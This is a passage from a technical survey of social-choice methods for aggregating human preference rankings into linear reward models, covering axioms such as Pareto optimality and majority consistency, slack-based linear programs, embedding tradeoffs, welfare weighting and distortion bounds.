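Linear Kemeny therefore ranks 2 above 1, even though all six voters rank 1 first. This violates both unanimity and majority consistency.

This is not obviously the wrong decision, because keeping the unanimous preference would mean overriding three others, each shared by five of the six voters. Unlike linear Kemeny, PO gives a unanimous preference priority over any number of near-unanimous ones.

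Requiring the output to respect unanimous pairs, as LCPO does, restores PO but loses separability. Ge and colleagues show this by adding a second group of three voters. Two of them submit the same ranking as the first group's voter who reverses candidates 3, 4 and 5. The third reverses only 1 and 2. With suitable tie-breaking, each group separately returns the ranking that reverses 3, 4 and 5. In the combined group, eight of the nine voters rank 1 first, but the preference for 1 over 2 is no longer unanimous, so the output no longer has to respect it. Reversing 1 and 2 gives 32 disagreements, compared with 34 for the ranking that both groups chose separately. The rule therefore puts candidate 2 first, which also violates majority consistency.

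Kemeny is also hard to compute. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proved that even with three voters, deciding whether some ranking has at most a given number of disagreements with them is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all large instances. The same is true of linear Kemeny, because with enough features every ranking is feasible and the two rules coincide.

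With few features, searching only the feasible rankings can be easier. Elkind and colleagues report a polynomial-time algorithm, which *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) credits to Hamm and co-authors, for the corresponding problem with Euclidean preferences when the candidates' positions are given and the number of dimensions is fixed. A guarantee for a fixed number of dimensions is of little use for embeddings with thousands of them.

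Leximax plurality fills positions as leximax Copeland does, but orders candidates by their number of first-place votes. The candidate with the most first-place votes can always come first, because at least one voter's feasible ranking starts with it. The rule therefore satisfies majority consistency and winner monotonicity. It also satisfies separability, because first-place votes add up across groups and the feasible rankings do not depend on the votes.

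Ge and colleagues do not claim that leximax plurality satisfies PO or PMC, and small examples show that both can fail. If a single voter ranks A, B, C, then B and C have no first-place votes, so tie-breaking may put C above B, which violates PO. PMC fails when four voters rank A, B, C, three rank C, B, A and two rank B, A, C. B beats A by 5 votes to 4 and C by 6 to 3, but it comes last because it has the fewest first-place votes.

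The table compares the rules. A dash means that neither Ge and colleagues nor the examples here settle that combination.

| Rule | PO | PMC | Majority consistency | Winner monotonicity | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTL loss | Fails | Fails | Fails | – | – |
| Majority-based loss | Fails | Holds | – | – | – |
| Leximax Copeland | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| LCPO | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
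| Linear Kemeny | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Linear Kemeny subject to PO | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Leximax plurality | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Two sets of entries go slightly beyond what Ge and colleagues state. Leximax Copeland, which is LCPO without the unanimity constraints, satisfies three of the axioms by the same arguments as LCPO. Both versions of linear Kemeny satisfy winner monotonicity because, when a voter moves the winner up past k candidates, the number of disagreements falls by k for rankings that put the winner first and by at most k for any other ranking.

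No rule in the table satisfies all five axioms. Ge and colleagues leave open which combinations of axioms are compatible in the linear model.

### Limits of LCPO

LCPO ignores margins of victory, so it can choose a questionable winner when the majority's first choice is infeasible. In the nine-candidate example with 101 voters, one favours c₁⁺, 40 favour c₂⁺, 30 favour c₃⁺ and 30 favour c₄⁺. The majority ranking is the same as before. LCPO cannot put a* first, so it considers c₁⁺ next, which has the next-highest Copeland score. Because one voter prefers c₁⁺ to a*, the preference for a* is not unanimous, and LCPO puts c₁⁺ first even though the other 100 voters prefer a*. If that one voter switched to c₂⁺, LCPO would put c₂⁺ first. Linear Kemeny takes margins into account and puts c₂⁺ first in both cases.

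Ge and colleagues describe the leximax procedure as a general tool, so a developer who cares about margins could replace the Copeland scores with Borda scores. With the same unanimity constraints, the resulting rule would rank c₂⁺ first in this example and still satisfy PO. But it would not satisfy PMC, because Borda violates PMC even when every ranking is feasible.

Another limitation is that the formal model assumes every voter ranks every candidate, which is impossible with thousands of responses. Ge and colleagues reply that LCPO needs only the majority's preference on each pair and whether that preference is unanimous, which a developer could estimate from a sample of voters.

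Sampling works better for majorities than for unanimity. A modest sample usually identifies the winner of a 70–30 vote, but it cannot confirm that everyone agrees. If 5% of the population disagrees with a preference, a random sample of 20 annotators has a 36% chance of containing no one who disagrees. One mistaken click can also hide real unanimity and remove a constraint. Unanimity becomes rarer in larger groups, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out, so LCPO may have few constraints left to enforce when there are many annotators.

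If only one annotator labeled each pair, every recorded preference would count as unanimous. LCPO would then have to satisfy all of them at once, which may be impossible if the annotators disagree.

Ge and colleagues also suggest fitting a parameter vector to each voter's comparisons and using it to predict that voter's complete ranking, as researchers have done in earlier voting systems. Every predicted ranking is then feasible, but the result is only as good as the individual models, and each annotator has to answer enough questions to fit one.

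LCPO determines a ranking but not the sizes of the reward gaps. In the six-candidate example, (10, 40) and (100, 400) are equally good outputs. The next stage of training depends on the gaps, so a developer using LCPO would need another way to set them. BTL fitting sets the gaps, which partly reflect how strongly the votes favour each side.

The number of linear programs could also be a problem. In the worst case, 1,000 candidates require about 500,000 programs, and 100,000 candidates require about five billion. Nasipuri and colleagues note that each program has to include all the unanimous pairs. Their experiments compare their method with linear BTL fitting but not with LCPO, and Ge and colleagues report no experiments, so the case for LCPO rests entirely on its axiomatic guarantees.

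Those guarantees depend on the assumption that every voter's ranking is feasible. Ge and colleagues justify it by supposing that the features are rich enough to capture voters' preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues object that testing this requires collecting complete rankings. If the assumption is false, there may be no θ that respects all the unanimous preferences. In that case, every candidate fails the test for the first position and LCPO returns nothing.

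## What can be done when no linear reward satisfies the axioms?

LCPO returns nothing when no parameter vector respects all the unanimous preferences, which can happen with only three candidates. In the earlier example, the candidates lie on a line, with a at 0, b at 1 and c at 2. If every annotator ranks them b, c, a, no linear reward can match the ranking because it can't put the middle candidate first. Yet anyone would submit this ranking if they wanted a moderate amount of the single feature and preferred too much to too little.

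Nasipuri and colleagues assume that annotators' rankings need not fit the embedding. By Gordan's theorem, a standard result on linear inequalities, a list of preferences is infeasible exactly when the feature differences can be given nonnegative weights, not all zero, that make their weighted sum zero. In the example, b minus a is 1 and b minus c is −1, so the differences sum to zero with equal weights. No θ can respect both preferences, because it would have to give each difference a positive reward, while the two rewards must sum to zero.

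A developer could add features until the ranking became feasible, or could relax the linear form. Nasipuri and colleagues relax the linear form.

### A correction for each candidate

They change the reward of candidate c to

r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c,

where ε_c is a correction, or slack, that belongs to c alone. With enough slack any ranking is possible, so they look for the smallest amount that will do. Their linear program chooses θ and the corrections to minimise the total slack, Σ |ε_c|, subject to

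- r(a) − r(b) ≥ η for every pair in which all voters, or a majority of them, prefer a to b;
- −1 ≤ θ_j ≤ 1 for every weight.

The margin η is the smallest reward gap that counts as respecting a preference. The limit on the weights fixes the scale. Without it, scaling up θ could raise any positive gap to η, and the slack would not measure anything.

For the three candidates on a line, with η = 0.1, the best solution is a weight of 0.05 and a correction of 0.15 for b. The rewards are then 0.2 for b, 0.1 for c and 0 for a.

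A majority cycle would make these constraints contradictory, with or without slack. If we dropped every majority constraint whenever there was a cycle and kept only the unanimous ones, a cycle among minor candidates could keep a candidate who beats every rival out of first place. Nasipuri and colleagues instead remove a feedback arc set, a set of majority preferences whose removal leaves no cycle. They order the candidates by number of majority defeats, fewest first, and delete each majority preference that contradicts this order. When every pair has a majority winner, this deletes at most five times the minimum number of preferences.

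The method never deletes a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers a to b, then b loses to a and to every candidate that beats a, so b has more defeats than a and comes later in the order. A candidate that beats all the others has no defeats and comes first. But in a simple three-way cycle, each candidate has one defeat, so the method uses an arbitrary tie-break to choose which majority to override.

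With slack, the reward satisfies PO, PMC and majority consistency on every profile. PMC no longer requires the majority ranking to be feasible, because slack makes every ranking feasible. The method also needs only one linear program, whereas LCPO may need m(m + 1)/2.

### What the total slack measures

For m candidates, the minimum total slack is at most η · ⌊m²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. To prove this, Nasipuri and colleagues set every weight to zero and space the candidates η apart, centred on zero. Four candidates then need corrections of 1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η and −1.5η, whose absolute values sum to 4η.

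The bound stays below a constant if η is at most about 1/m², but this mostly reflects the choice of units. In the three-candidate example, the minimum slack is 1.5η, so halving the margin halves the slack and leaves the ranking unchanged. It seems more informative to compare the slack with what a reward that ignored the features would need, which is 2η in this example. The single feature therefore reduces the required slack by only a quarter.

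The bound is also tight up to a constant factor. Suppose all the voters submit the same ranking, and the candidates are so close together that no permitted θ creates a gap of more than η/2 between any two. The corrections must then supply at least half of every required gap, so the total slack is at least (η/2) · ⌊m²/4⌋. The ranking may still be feasible. Positive slack therefore does not prove that no linear reward satisfies the axioms, since η may be larger than any margin the permitted weights can achieve.

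### Scoring responses that nobody has compared

Each correction belongs to a candidate that annotators have ranked, and there is no formula for the correction a new response should get. In the earlier seven-candidate example, the majority prefers the balanced candidate a* to every other candidate, but no linear reward can put it first. With η = 0.1, weights of (0.25, 0.15, 0.05) and a correction of 0.2375 give a* a reward of 0.35, ahead of c₁⁺ at 0.25. With no correction, a new response with almost the same features as a* would get about 0.11 and rank behind both c₁⁺ and c₂⁺.

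In practice, then, the developer can deploy only θ, and minimising slack can be a poor way to choose it. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one voter and one feature. The four candidates have feature values of −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. With η = 1, the slack program returns a weight of −0.016 and a total slack of 3.03. Without the corrections, that weight reverses four of the voter's six pairwise preferences, while any positive weight would reverse only two.

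Their second program therefore also charges the linear part for its mistakes. For every required preference of a over b, it adds

λ · max(0, η − ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩)

to the total slack. The charge is zero if θ alone ranks the pair correctly by at least η, and otherwise it grows with the shortfall. At λ = 0 this is the slack program again. A larger λ lowers the total shortfall and allows more slack, up to a ceiling of (η + Δ√d) · ⌊m²/4⌋, where Δ is the largest distance between two candidates in a required pair.

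A developer would most like to minimise the number of reversed pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that a version with whole-number variables, which adds a fixed penalty λ for each pair that misses the margin, minimises the number of misses when λ is large enough. No efficient method solves that version in general, so they penalise the size of the shortfall instead, but minimising the shortfall does not always minimise the number of misses. For the four-candidate example, they report that the program with λ = 30 selects a weight of 0.0158, which reverses only two pairs. But this weight has both more slack than the negative one (4.95 against 3.03) and a larger total shortfall (about 6.9 against 5.1), so the program as they define it would not select it at any λ. The candidate at 60 is so far from the others that its two large errors add up to more than four smaller ones.

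The required preferences depend only on which candidate wins each pairwise majority vote, so the linear part of either program is a C1 rule. Ge and colleagues proved that no C1 rule with a linear output always satisfies PO, even when every voter's ranking is feasible. LCPO therefore guarantees PO on the profiles where it works, while the deployable linear part of these programs does not. The full set of guarantees holds only for the reward with its corrections.

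### Tests on synthetic and real rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues compared both programs with a linear BTL fit, and counted how many required preferences each θ reversed without any slack.

In the synthetic tests, a random linear reward produced a reference ranking, and voters' rankings were drawn around it from the Mallows model, whose dispersion parameter controls how far they stray. The main test had 11 voters, 50 candidates and 25 features, with 20 random seeds. The program with the λ penalty reversed the fewest preferences at every level of dispersion. BTL did much worse, especially when voters disagreed more. With six candidates and five features, where every ranking is feasible, neither program reversed any preferences.

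The real rankings come from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine experiments, available as 2,710 small elections in PrefLib, a public library of preference data. In each election, five people gave their opinions on a topic, a language model wrote four statements meant to combine those opinions, and the five people ranked the statements. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 elections, with 2,000 statements in total, and used a pretrained sentence encoder to represent each statement and its question by 768 features.

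The results are percentages without counts. Four statements form six pairs, so 500 elections have at most 3,000 pairs, and the reported rates are consistent only if about a quarter of those pairs were unanimous. The counts in brackets are estimates on that basis.

| Method | All required pairs reversed | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear BTL | 17.51% (525) | 2.24% (17) | 22.71% (508) |
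| Slack program (λ = 0) | 1.59% (48) | 0.65% (5) | 1.91% (43) |
| Program with λ charge | 1.39% (42) | 0.44% (3) | 1.72% (39) |

Reversals fell from 17.51% with BTL to 1.39%. Nasipuri and colleagues describe this as a 16.12% reduction, but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 92%. The program with the λ penalty took 12 minutes to run, and BTL took 50.

These are errors on the same rankings that the methods were fitting, and 768 weights can fit a lot. Each election adds only three independent feature differences, so some θ can generally reproduce any rankings at all, even random ones, on 256 of the 500 elections. When Nasipuri and colleagues compressed the features, most of the advantage disappeared:

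| Features | BTL, all pairs | λ charge, all pairs | BTL, unanimous pairs | λ charge, unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.71% | 23.48% | 8.34% | 9.26% |
| 250 | 23.91% | 20.60% | 6.29% | 8.04% |
| 500 | 20.50% | 13.31% | 3.34% | 5.07% |
| 768 | 17.51% | 1.39% | 2.24% | 0.44% |

The total slack shows the same pattern. A reward that ignored the features would need at most 4η of slack per election, or 0.02 in total at the margin used, η = 0.00001. The slack program used 0.0021 with 768 features, about a tenth of that limit, and 0.0126 with 150 features, nearly two-thirds of it.

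With 150 to 500 features, BTL reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the program designed to protect them. This is probably because BTL counts votes, so a 5–0 preference affects the fit more than a 3–2 one, while the program treats all required pairs alike.

The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the programs aim directly at majority preferences, which the test measures, while BTL fits vote shares. It omits LCPO and also BTL fitted to majority labels, which would have been a closer rival. Nasipuri and colleagues also limited BTL's weights to between −1 and 1 and stopped its optimiser after at most 100 steps, without reporting whether it had converged.

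They describe no test on held-out rankings, so it is unknown whether their θ predicts preferences on new questions better than BTL does. They also did not train a language model on any of the rewards. The results show that BTL leaves many avoidable reversals in the data it fits, but not that removing them gives users better answers.

### Whether richer features would help

Adding features makes more rankings feasible, but it cannot remove a majority cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates the error due to coarse features from the error due to cycles. Its reward is g(φ(y)), where φ is the embedding of a response y and the score head g can be any function, linear or not.

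For two responses y and y′, let p be the average probability that an annotator prefers y. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the embedding cannot distinguish from this one. They compare the reward's cross-entropy loss with the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve, and prove that the excess is exactly

average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′))).

Here σ is the logistic function from the BTL model, and KL(p ‖ q) is the extra loss from predicting q when the true probability is p. Dong and colleagues call the term with p and p̃ the embedding loss, which arises when the embedding merges responses that people tell apart. The other term is the agreement cost, which remains when no reward can match the preferences that the embedding captures.

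They illustrate this with three responses in a cycle, each beating the next with probability 2/3. The features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An embedding that keeps only the first feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third, and the preferences it reveals all average out to 50–50. With both features the cycle is visible. Giving all three responses the same reward is the best fit in both cases, and the excess losses are:

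| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the excess loss for any δ between 0 and ½:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) · P.

In this formula, e is the average squared difference between p and p̃, and ℓ is ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). P is the probability that three random responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability at least ½ + δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided majority. The theorem covers rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than p̃. The cycle term appears because reward gaps around a cycle must sum to zero, while the log-odds of the preferences sum to at least 3ℓ. In the example with both features, the bound is 0.012 and the true excess is 0.038.

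If each larger embedding keeps every distinction made by the smaller ones, adding features never increases e and never decreases the lower bound that Dong and colleagues prove on P. They conclude that the best number of features depends on the dataset and may lie between the extremes.

A higher bound on the cycle term does not necessarily mean a higher total loss. If a larger embedding keeps all the old distinctions, every reward available before is still available, so the lowest achievable loss cannot go up. The example shows a milder form of the usual danger, in which the error moves from one column to the other but the total stays the same.

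Dong and colleagues tested the decomposition on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot answers. As predicted, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added features. They also report that the sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. This could not happen with nested embeddings and an exactly fitted reward, so the cause may be incomplete optimisation. They ran the same tests on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they held the model fixed instead of refitting it to each embedding. A smaller embedding might still predict new comparisons better, because it has less room to overfit, but their theory doesn't address this because it concerns the loss on the full distribution of comparisons.

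A linear score head can fail to match people's preferences even when those preferences contain no cycle. For example, candidates a, b and c could sit at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with everyone ranking b first, c second and a last. The embedding distinguishes all three candidates, so a flexible score head could fit these preferences perfectly, but a linear one has to get at least one pairwise comparison wrong. Cover's device of adding a squared feature would fix this case, because weights of 4 on the position and −1.5 on its square give a, b and c rewards of 0, 2.5 and 2.

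## How close to the highest total welfare can a rule get from rankings alone?

Axioms such as PO and PMC concern the order in which voters rank candidates, not how much they care about it. Economists often judge a decision by its total welfare instead, meaning the sum of everyone's utilities. In the linear model, a voter's utility for a candidate is the reward that their own parameter vector gives it, so the total is

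Σᵢ ⟨θᵢ, x_c⟩ = ⟨Σᵢ θᵢ, x_c⟩.

The total is therefore a linear reward whose weights are the sum of the voters' parameter vectors. Dividing the sum by n gives the average parameter vector, which ranks the candidates in the same order. Restricting the output to linear rewards thus never prevents a rule from ranking candidates by total welfare, although it can prevent a rule from following the majority.

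Averaging the voters' vectors guarantees PO, even for candidates that nobody has compared. If every voter prefers a to b, every term in the sum is larger for a.

A candidate that wins every majority vote can have much lower total welfare than its rivals. In the earlier seven-candidate example, a* beats every rival in a majority vote, but its total utility is 0.975, while the three specialists have totals of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2. Each specialist has high utility for one voter and low utility for the other two, but the votes do not record the size of these differences.

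### The problem of scale

Multiplying a voter's parameter vector by ten leaves their ranking unchanged but gives them ten times as much influence on the total. In the six-candidate example, the voters have parameter vectors (1, 4), (1, 4) and (−1, 0), which add up to (1, 8). The table shows this total and the totals for two other scalings that produce the same rankings.

| Scaling | Sum of weights | a | a′ | b | b′ | c′ | c |
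|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | (1, 8) | 10 | 9.9 | 9 | 8.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Third voter multiplied by ten | (−8, 8) | −8 | −7.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Every vector scaled to length one | (−0.51, 1.94) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 0.15 | 0 |

All three sums put c′ above c, as PO requires. But the highest total is a's in the top row, c′'s in the middle row and b′'s in the bottom row. The middle row also puts c above a, although two of the three voters prefer a. The rankings don't determine which row is right, so a rule that uses only rankings cannot always find the candidate with the highest total.

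### Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums

John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem is the best-known argument for adding up utilities. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes. Suppose that each person's preferences, and society's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so a lottery's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Then society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, plus a constant.

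In the linear model, the same conclusion follows from geometry. If all voters are indifferent to moving a candidate's features in some direction, that move must leave the collective reward unchanged. The collective parameter vector is then orthogonal to every direction that is orthogonal to all the voters' vectors, so it must be a linear combination of those vectors. Ruling out negative weights requires a stronger condition, such as the version of PO that covers all possible candidates.

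The theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying a person's utilities by ten changes none of their choices between lotteries, so giving the vector (−10, 0) a weight of one is the same as giving (−1, 0) a weight of ten. Someone has to decide how one person's gains compare with another's, because this can't be determined from choices alone.

### When the average voter and the majority agree

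Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, proved a "mean voter theorem" that limits how many voters can disagree with the average voter, whose parameter vector is the mean of all the voters' vectors. The theorem assumes that utilities are linear in the voters' parameters and that the voter distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Normal distributions are log-concave, as are uniform distributions over any convex region. If the average voter prefers a to b, then at most 1 − 1/e of the voters, or about 63.2%, prefer b to a. Caplin and Nalebuff round this up to 64%, so the average voter's favourite candidate never loses to a rival under a rule that requires a 64% majority. The bound does not depend on the number of features.

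It comes from the distribution of how much more each voter values a than b. With linear utilities, this gap is the inner product of θ with a fixed vector, so if θ has a log-concave distribution, the gap does too. The most lopsided case is an exponential distribution. If the gap is an exponential variable with mean one, shifted down by one, the average gap is zero. But 63.2% of voters prefer b, each by less than one unit, while the other 36.8% prefer a, some by several units.

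A log-concave distribution has a single peak, so the theorem does not cover a population that splits into separate camps. The six-candidate example has two camps, and when the third voter's vector is multiplied by ten, the average voter's preference goes against that of a two-thirds majority. The theorem also takes the scale of each voter's vector as given, and rescaling the vectors individually changes both the average and the shape of the distribution.

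### The weights that pooled training implies

A developer who pools everyone's comparisons also gives people weights, usually without choosing them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, derive these weights for linear utilities. They measure a person's welfare by how much better the model's choices are for that person than a coin toss between the two responses. If x_z is the difference between the two responses' features in comparison z, and the model chooses the first response with probability p_z, then voter i's welfare is

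⟨θᵢ, ψ⟩, where ψ = average of (p_z − ½) · x_z.

They call ψ the model's impact. Two models with the same impact are equally good for every voter, even if they answer individual questions differently.

In a linear BTL fit, as noted earlier, the differences between predicted and actual choices, weighted by x_z, average to zero, so replacing the predicted probabilities in ψ with the actual vote shares doesn't change ψ. Each person therefore gets the same welfare from the fitted model as from picking one of each question's labels at random and following it.

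A person's weight is therefore their share of the labels. Someone who supplied 10% of the labels on every comparison has ten times the influence of someone who supplied 1%. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, how strongly they feel has no effect, and the procedure is a random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen person decides. If their choices follow the BTL model, intensity has a limited effect. An annotator with a utility gap of 1 picks their preferred response 73% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than a coin toss would. With a gap of 10, they pick it almost every time, about 50 points more often than a coin toss, so caring ten times as much gives them only about 2.2 times the influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any annotator with some weight can gain by answering as if they cared more than they do.

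The equivalence holds only if users ask the same mix of questions that annotators answered and the deployed model chooses with the fitted probabilities. Training that strongly favours high rewards, as in the β = 5 example in the first section, breaks the equivalence because the model then almost always chooses the majority's preferred option, even when the majority is modest.

In the worst case, a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest total welfare. This happens when one person's strong preference nearly cancels out everyone else's weak opposing preferences, so that the best policy depends on some small interest they all share. The outcome of a random dictatorship instead depends mainly on the dispute. To measure the loss in less extreme cases, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a parameter vector to each participant in four datasets and compared the total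 welfare under an equal-weight random dictatorship with the highest achievable total.

| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing kidney recipients | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Comparing chatbot responses (2,387 annotators) | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Distributing donated food (19 participants) | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine, a set of trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the average gap between the majority's and minority's shares of people, so the loss was greatest where people disagreed most. These figures depend on treating the fitted vectors as utilities. BTL fitting gives longer vectors to people who answer consistently, so they count toward the "highest total" as if they cared more.

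In the chatbot data, the model that maximised total welfare served some annotators worse than a coin toss would have. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for each person. This is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of welfare, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Setting a minimum lowered average welfare in this dataset, mainly because it was hard to meet for a small number of people.

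### Measuring the loss from using rankings

If a rule sees only rankings, we can ask how bad its choice could be in the worst case. Distortion is the standard measure. For a given profile, it is the largest possible value of

highest total utility of any candidate / expected total utility of the rule's choice,

over all the utilities that are consistent with the rankings. A rule's overall distortion is its worst value over all profiles. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always achieves the highest total, and a distortion of 4 means that it always achieves at least a quarter of it.

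Suppose there are two features and two candidates, A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1). Each voter's weights are nonnegative and add up to one. Of 100 voters, 51 prefer A and 49 prefer B. The 51 might be almost indifferent, with weights close to (0.5, 0.5), while the 49 care only about B's feature. A's total is then about 25.5 and B's about 74.5, so electing A has a distortion of 74.5/25.5, or 2.92. Electing B has a slightly higher worst-case distortion, 3.08, which occurs when the 51 care only about A's feature and the 49 are almost indifferent. A lottery that picks A with probability 0.507 has a distortion of only 1.50 in either case, because the better candidate always has about an even chance of winning.

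In ordinary elections, theorists often assume that each voter's utilities over the candidates are nonnegative and add up to one. Even then, the best deterministic rule has a distortion that grows in proportion to m², and the best lottery's grows in proportion to √m. Such bounds say little about chatbots, where the number of possible responses is astronomical. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, replaced m with the number of features, d. They assume that:

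- all features and all voters' weights are nonnegative;
- each candidate's features add up to one, and so do each voter's weights;
- each voter's parameter vector is a combination of the candidates' feature vectors with no negative coefficients.

The condition on sums sets the scale by giving every voter the same total weight. Without it, one voter could care so much about a single feature that their favourite had the highest total welfare even if everyone else opposed it, and distortion would have no limit. The condition on combinations ensures that the candidates offer each voter something they value. Together, the conditions guarantee each voter a utility of at least 1/d from their favourite candidate. They are much stronger than the assumptions of the original linear model. For example, they exclude the third voter in the six-candidate example, who has a negative weight, and ordinary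 language-model embeddings, which contain negative numbers.

In return, the bounds do not depend on how many near-copies of a response the developer samples. A duplicate has the same features as the original, so adding it provides no new information about the voters and no new way for the rule to fail.

### Rules that pick one winner

No deterministic rule's distortion can grow more slowly than d². A proof for ordinary elections also works here, with one candidate for each feature. Two candidates, a and b, get no first-place votes, and the other d − 2 split the first-place votes equally. Half the voters rank a second and the other half rank b second, and voters with the same first choice also have the same second choice.

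If the rule picks a or b, its choice might have zero total welfare, because every voter might care only about their first choice. If it picks another candidate, c, that candidate's n/(d − 2) supporters might value all features equally and get 1/d each from c, while everyone else gets nothing. The half of the electorate that does not include c's supporters might value their second choice almost as much as their first, getting about ½ each from it. That second choice then has a total welfare of at least n/4, which is about d²/4 times c's total of n/(d(d − 2)).

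Plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first-place votes, does much worse when there are many candidates. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik put its distortion on the order of d times the smaller of m and n. In their example for the lower bound, they place the plurality winner at the centre of the feature space, with 1/d of every feature, but mistakenly count only its supporters' utility. That candidate gives every voter a utility of exactly 1/d, so the example's distortion is at most d.

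Moving the winner to a corner fixes the problem. Suppose there are ten features and 100 voters. Of these voters, 98 care only about the first feature, and each votes for a different one of 98 near-identical candidates that have only that feature. The other two voters value all features almost equally, and both vote for a candidate that has only the second feature. That candidate wins with two votes and has a total welfare of 0.2, while each losing candidate has a total of about 98.2, so the distortion is about 491.

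Maximum coordinate plurality avoids this kind of vote-splitting. For each feature, it keeps one candidate with the highest value on that feature. It then discards all the other candidates and holds a plurality vote among those it kept. In the ten-feature example, it keeps only one of the 98 near-copies, which wins with 98 votes.

The proof that its distortion is at most d³ is short:

1. A voter's d weights add up to one, so their largest weight is at least 1/d.
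2. Each voter's vector is an average of candidates' vectors, so some candidate has a value of at least 1/d on that same feature. The rule keeps a candidate at least as good on it.
3. That candidate gives the voter a utility of at least 1/d · 1/d = 1/d².
4. At most d candidates remain, so the winner gets at least n/d votes. Its total is therefore at least n/d³, and no candidate's total can exceed n.

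This leaves a gap between d² and d³ for deterministic rules. The rule also needs the candidates' features as input, and it is not known whether any deterministic rule without them can have a distortion that depends only on d.

### Lotteries

Randomising reduces the worst case considerably. The simplest lottery in the paper, uniform projection, ignores the votes altogether. It chooses probabilities so that the expected feature vector, x, has the largest possible sum of logarithms, Σ ln xⱼ, which pushes x towards having some of everything. At the optimum, Σ vⱼ/xⱼ is at most d for every voter v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

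1 = (Σ vⱼ)² ≤ (Σ vⱼ/xⱼ) · (Σ vⱼxⱼ),

so every voter has an expected utility of at least 1/d. The highest possible utility is one, which makes the distortion at most d.

A linear stable lottery uses this as a fallback. It also uses an existing result that, for any profile and any committee size k, there is a random way of choosing committees so that, for every candidate c, the expected number of voters who prefer c to every member of the committee is at most n/k. The rule sets k to √d. With probability one half, it draws a committee in this way and picks one of its members at random. Otherwise it uses uniform projection.

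Let c be the candidate with the highest total utility. On average, at most n/√d voters prefer c to every committee member, and each of them loses at most one unit. Every other voter gets at least as much utility from some member as from c. The members' combined expected total is therefore at least c's total minus n/√d. Uniform projection always achieves at least n/d, and √d times that amount covers the loss. The even mixture of the two achieves at least 1/(2√d) of the highest total.

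No lottery can do better than the order of √d. Suppose √d groups of equal size each rank a different candidate first. Any rule gives at least one of these candidates a probability of 1/√d or less, and that candidate's supporters might be the only voters with strong preferences.

| Rule | Uses the candidates' features | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Order of d · min(m, n) |
| Maximum coordinate plurality | Yes | At most d³ |
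| Random dictatorship | No | Between the orders of d and d³ |
| Committee lottery with k = 2d | No | At most 4d |
| Uniform projection | Yes | At most d |
| Linear stable lottery | Yes | At most 2√d |

Random dictatorship has a finite bound here. It had none in the analysis of pooled training, where the worst case relied on opposing preferences that nearly cancelled out. That cannot happen here, because no utility is negative and every voter gets at least 1/d from their favourite candidate.

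Even the best of these guarantees is weak for a realistic embedding. With 768 features, 2√d is about 55, so a linear stable lottery could achieve less than 2% of the highest total. The guarantees also depend on how we normalise the vectors. If each vector instead has a Euclidean length of one, the lowest possible distortion is between the orders of d^¼ and √d for a lottery, and between d^1.5 and d² for a deterministic rule.

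### The best choice for a particular set of rankings

A developer with actual rankings does not need a rule that works for every profile. Each voter's ranking confines their vector to a region, as described earlier, and total welfare depends only on the average of the vectors. Let F be the set of averages that are possible given everyone's rankings. The best lottery then has probabilities p_c that make β as large as possible, subject to

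⟨Σ p_c x_c, v⟩ ≥ β · ⟨x_b, v⟩ for every candidate b and every v in F.

The rule's distortion is 1/β. In the example with candidates A and B, the average weight on the first feature could be anything from 0.255 to 0.755. Solving the program gives the probability of 0.507.

F contains infinitely many vectors, so no one can write out all the constraints. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik start with a few, solve the program, and use another linear program to look for a v in F whose constraint the solution violates. They add that constraint and repeat until there are no violations. The method also works with incomplete rankings, because each comparison adds an inequality. It relies on the weights adding up to one. If the weights instead had Euclidean length one, F would not be convex and the problem would probably have no efficient exact solution.

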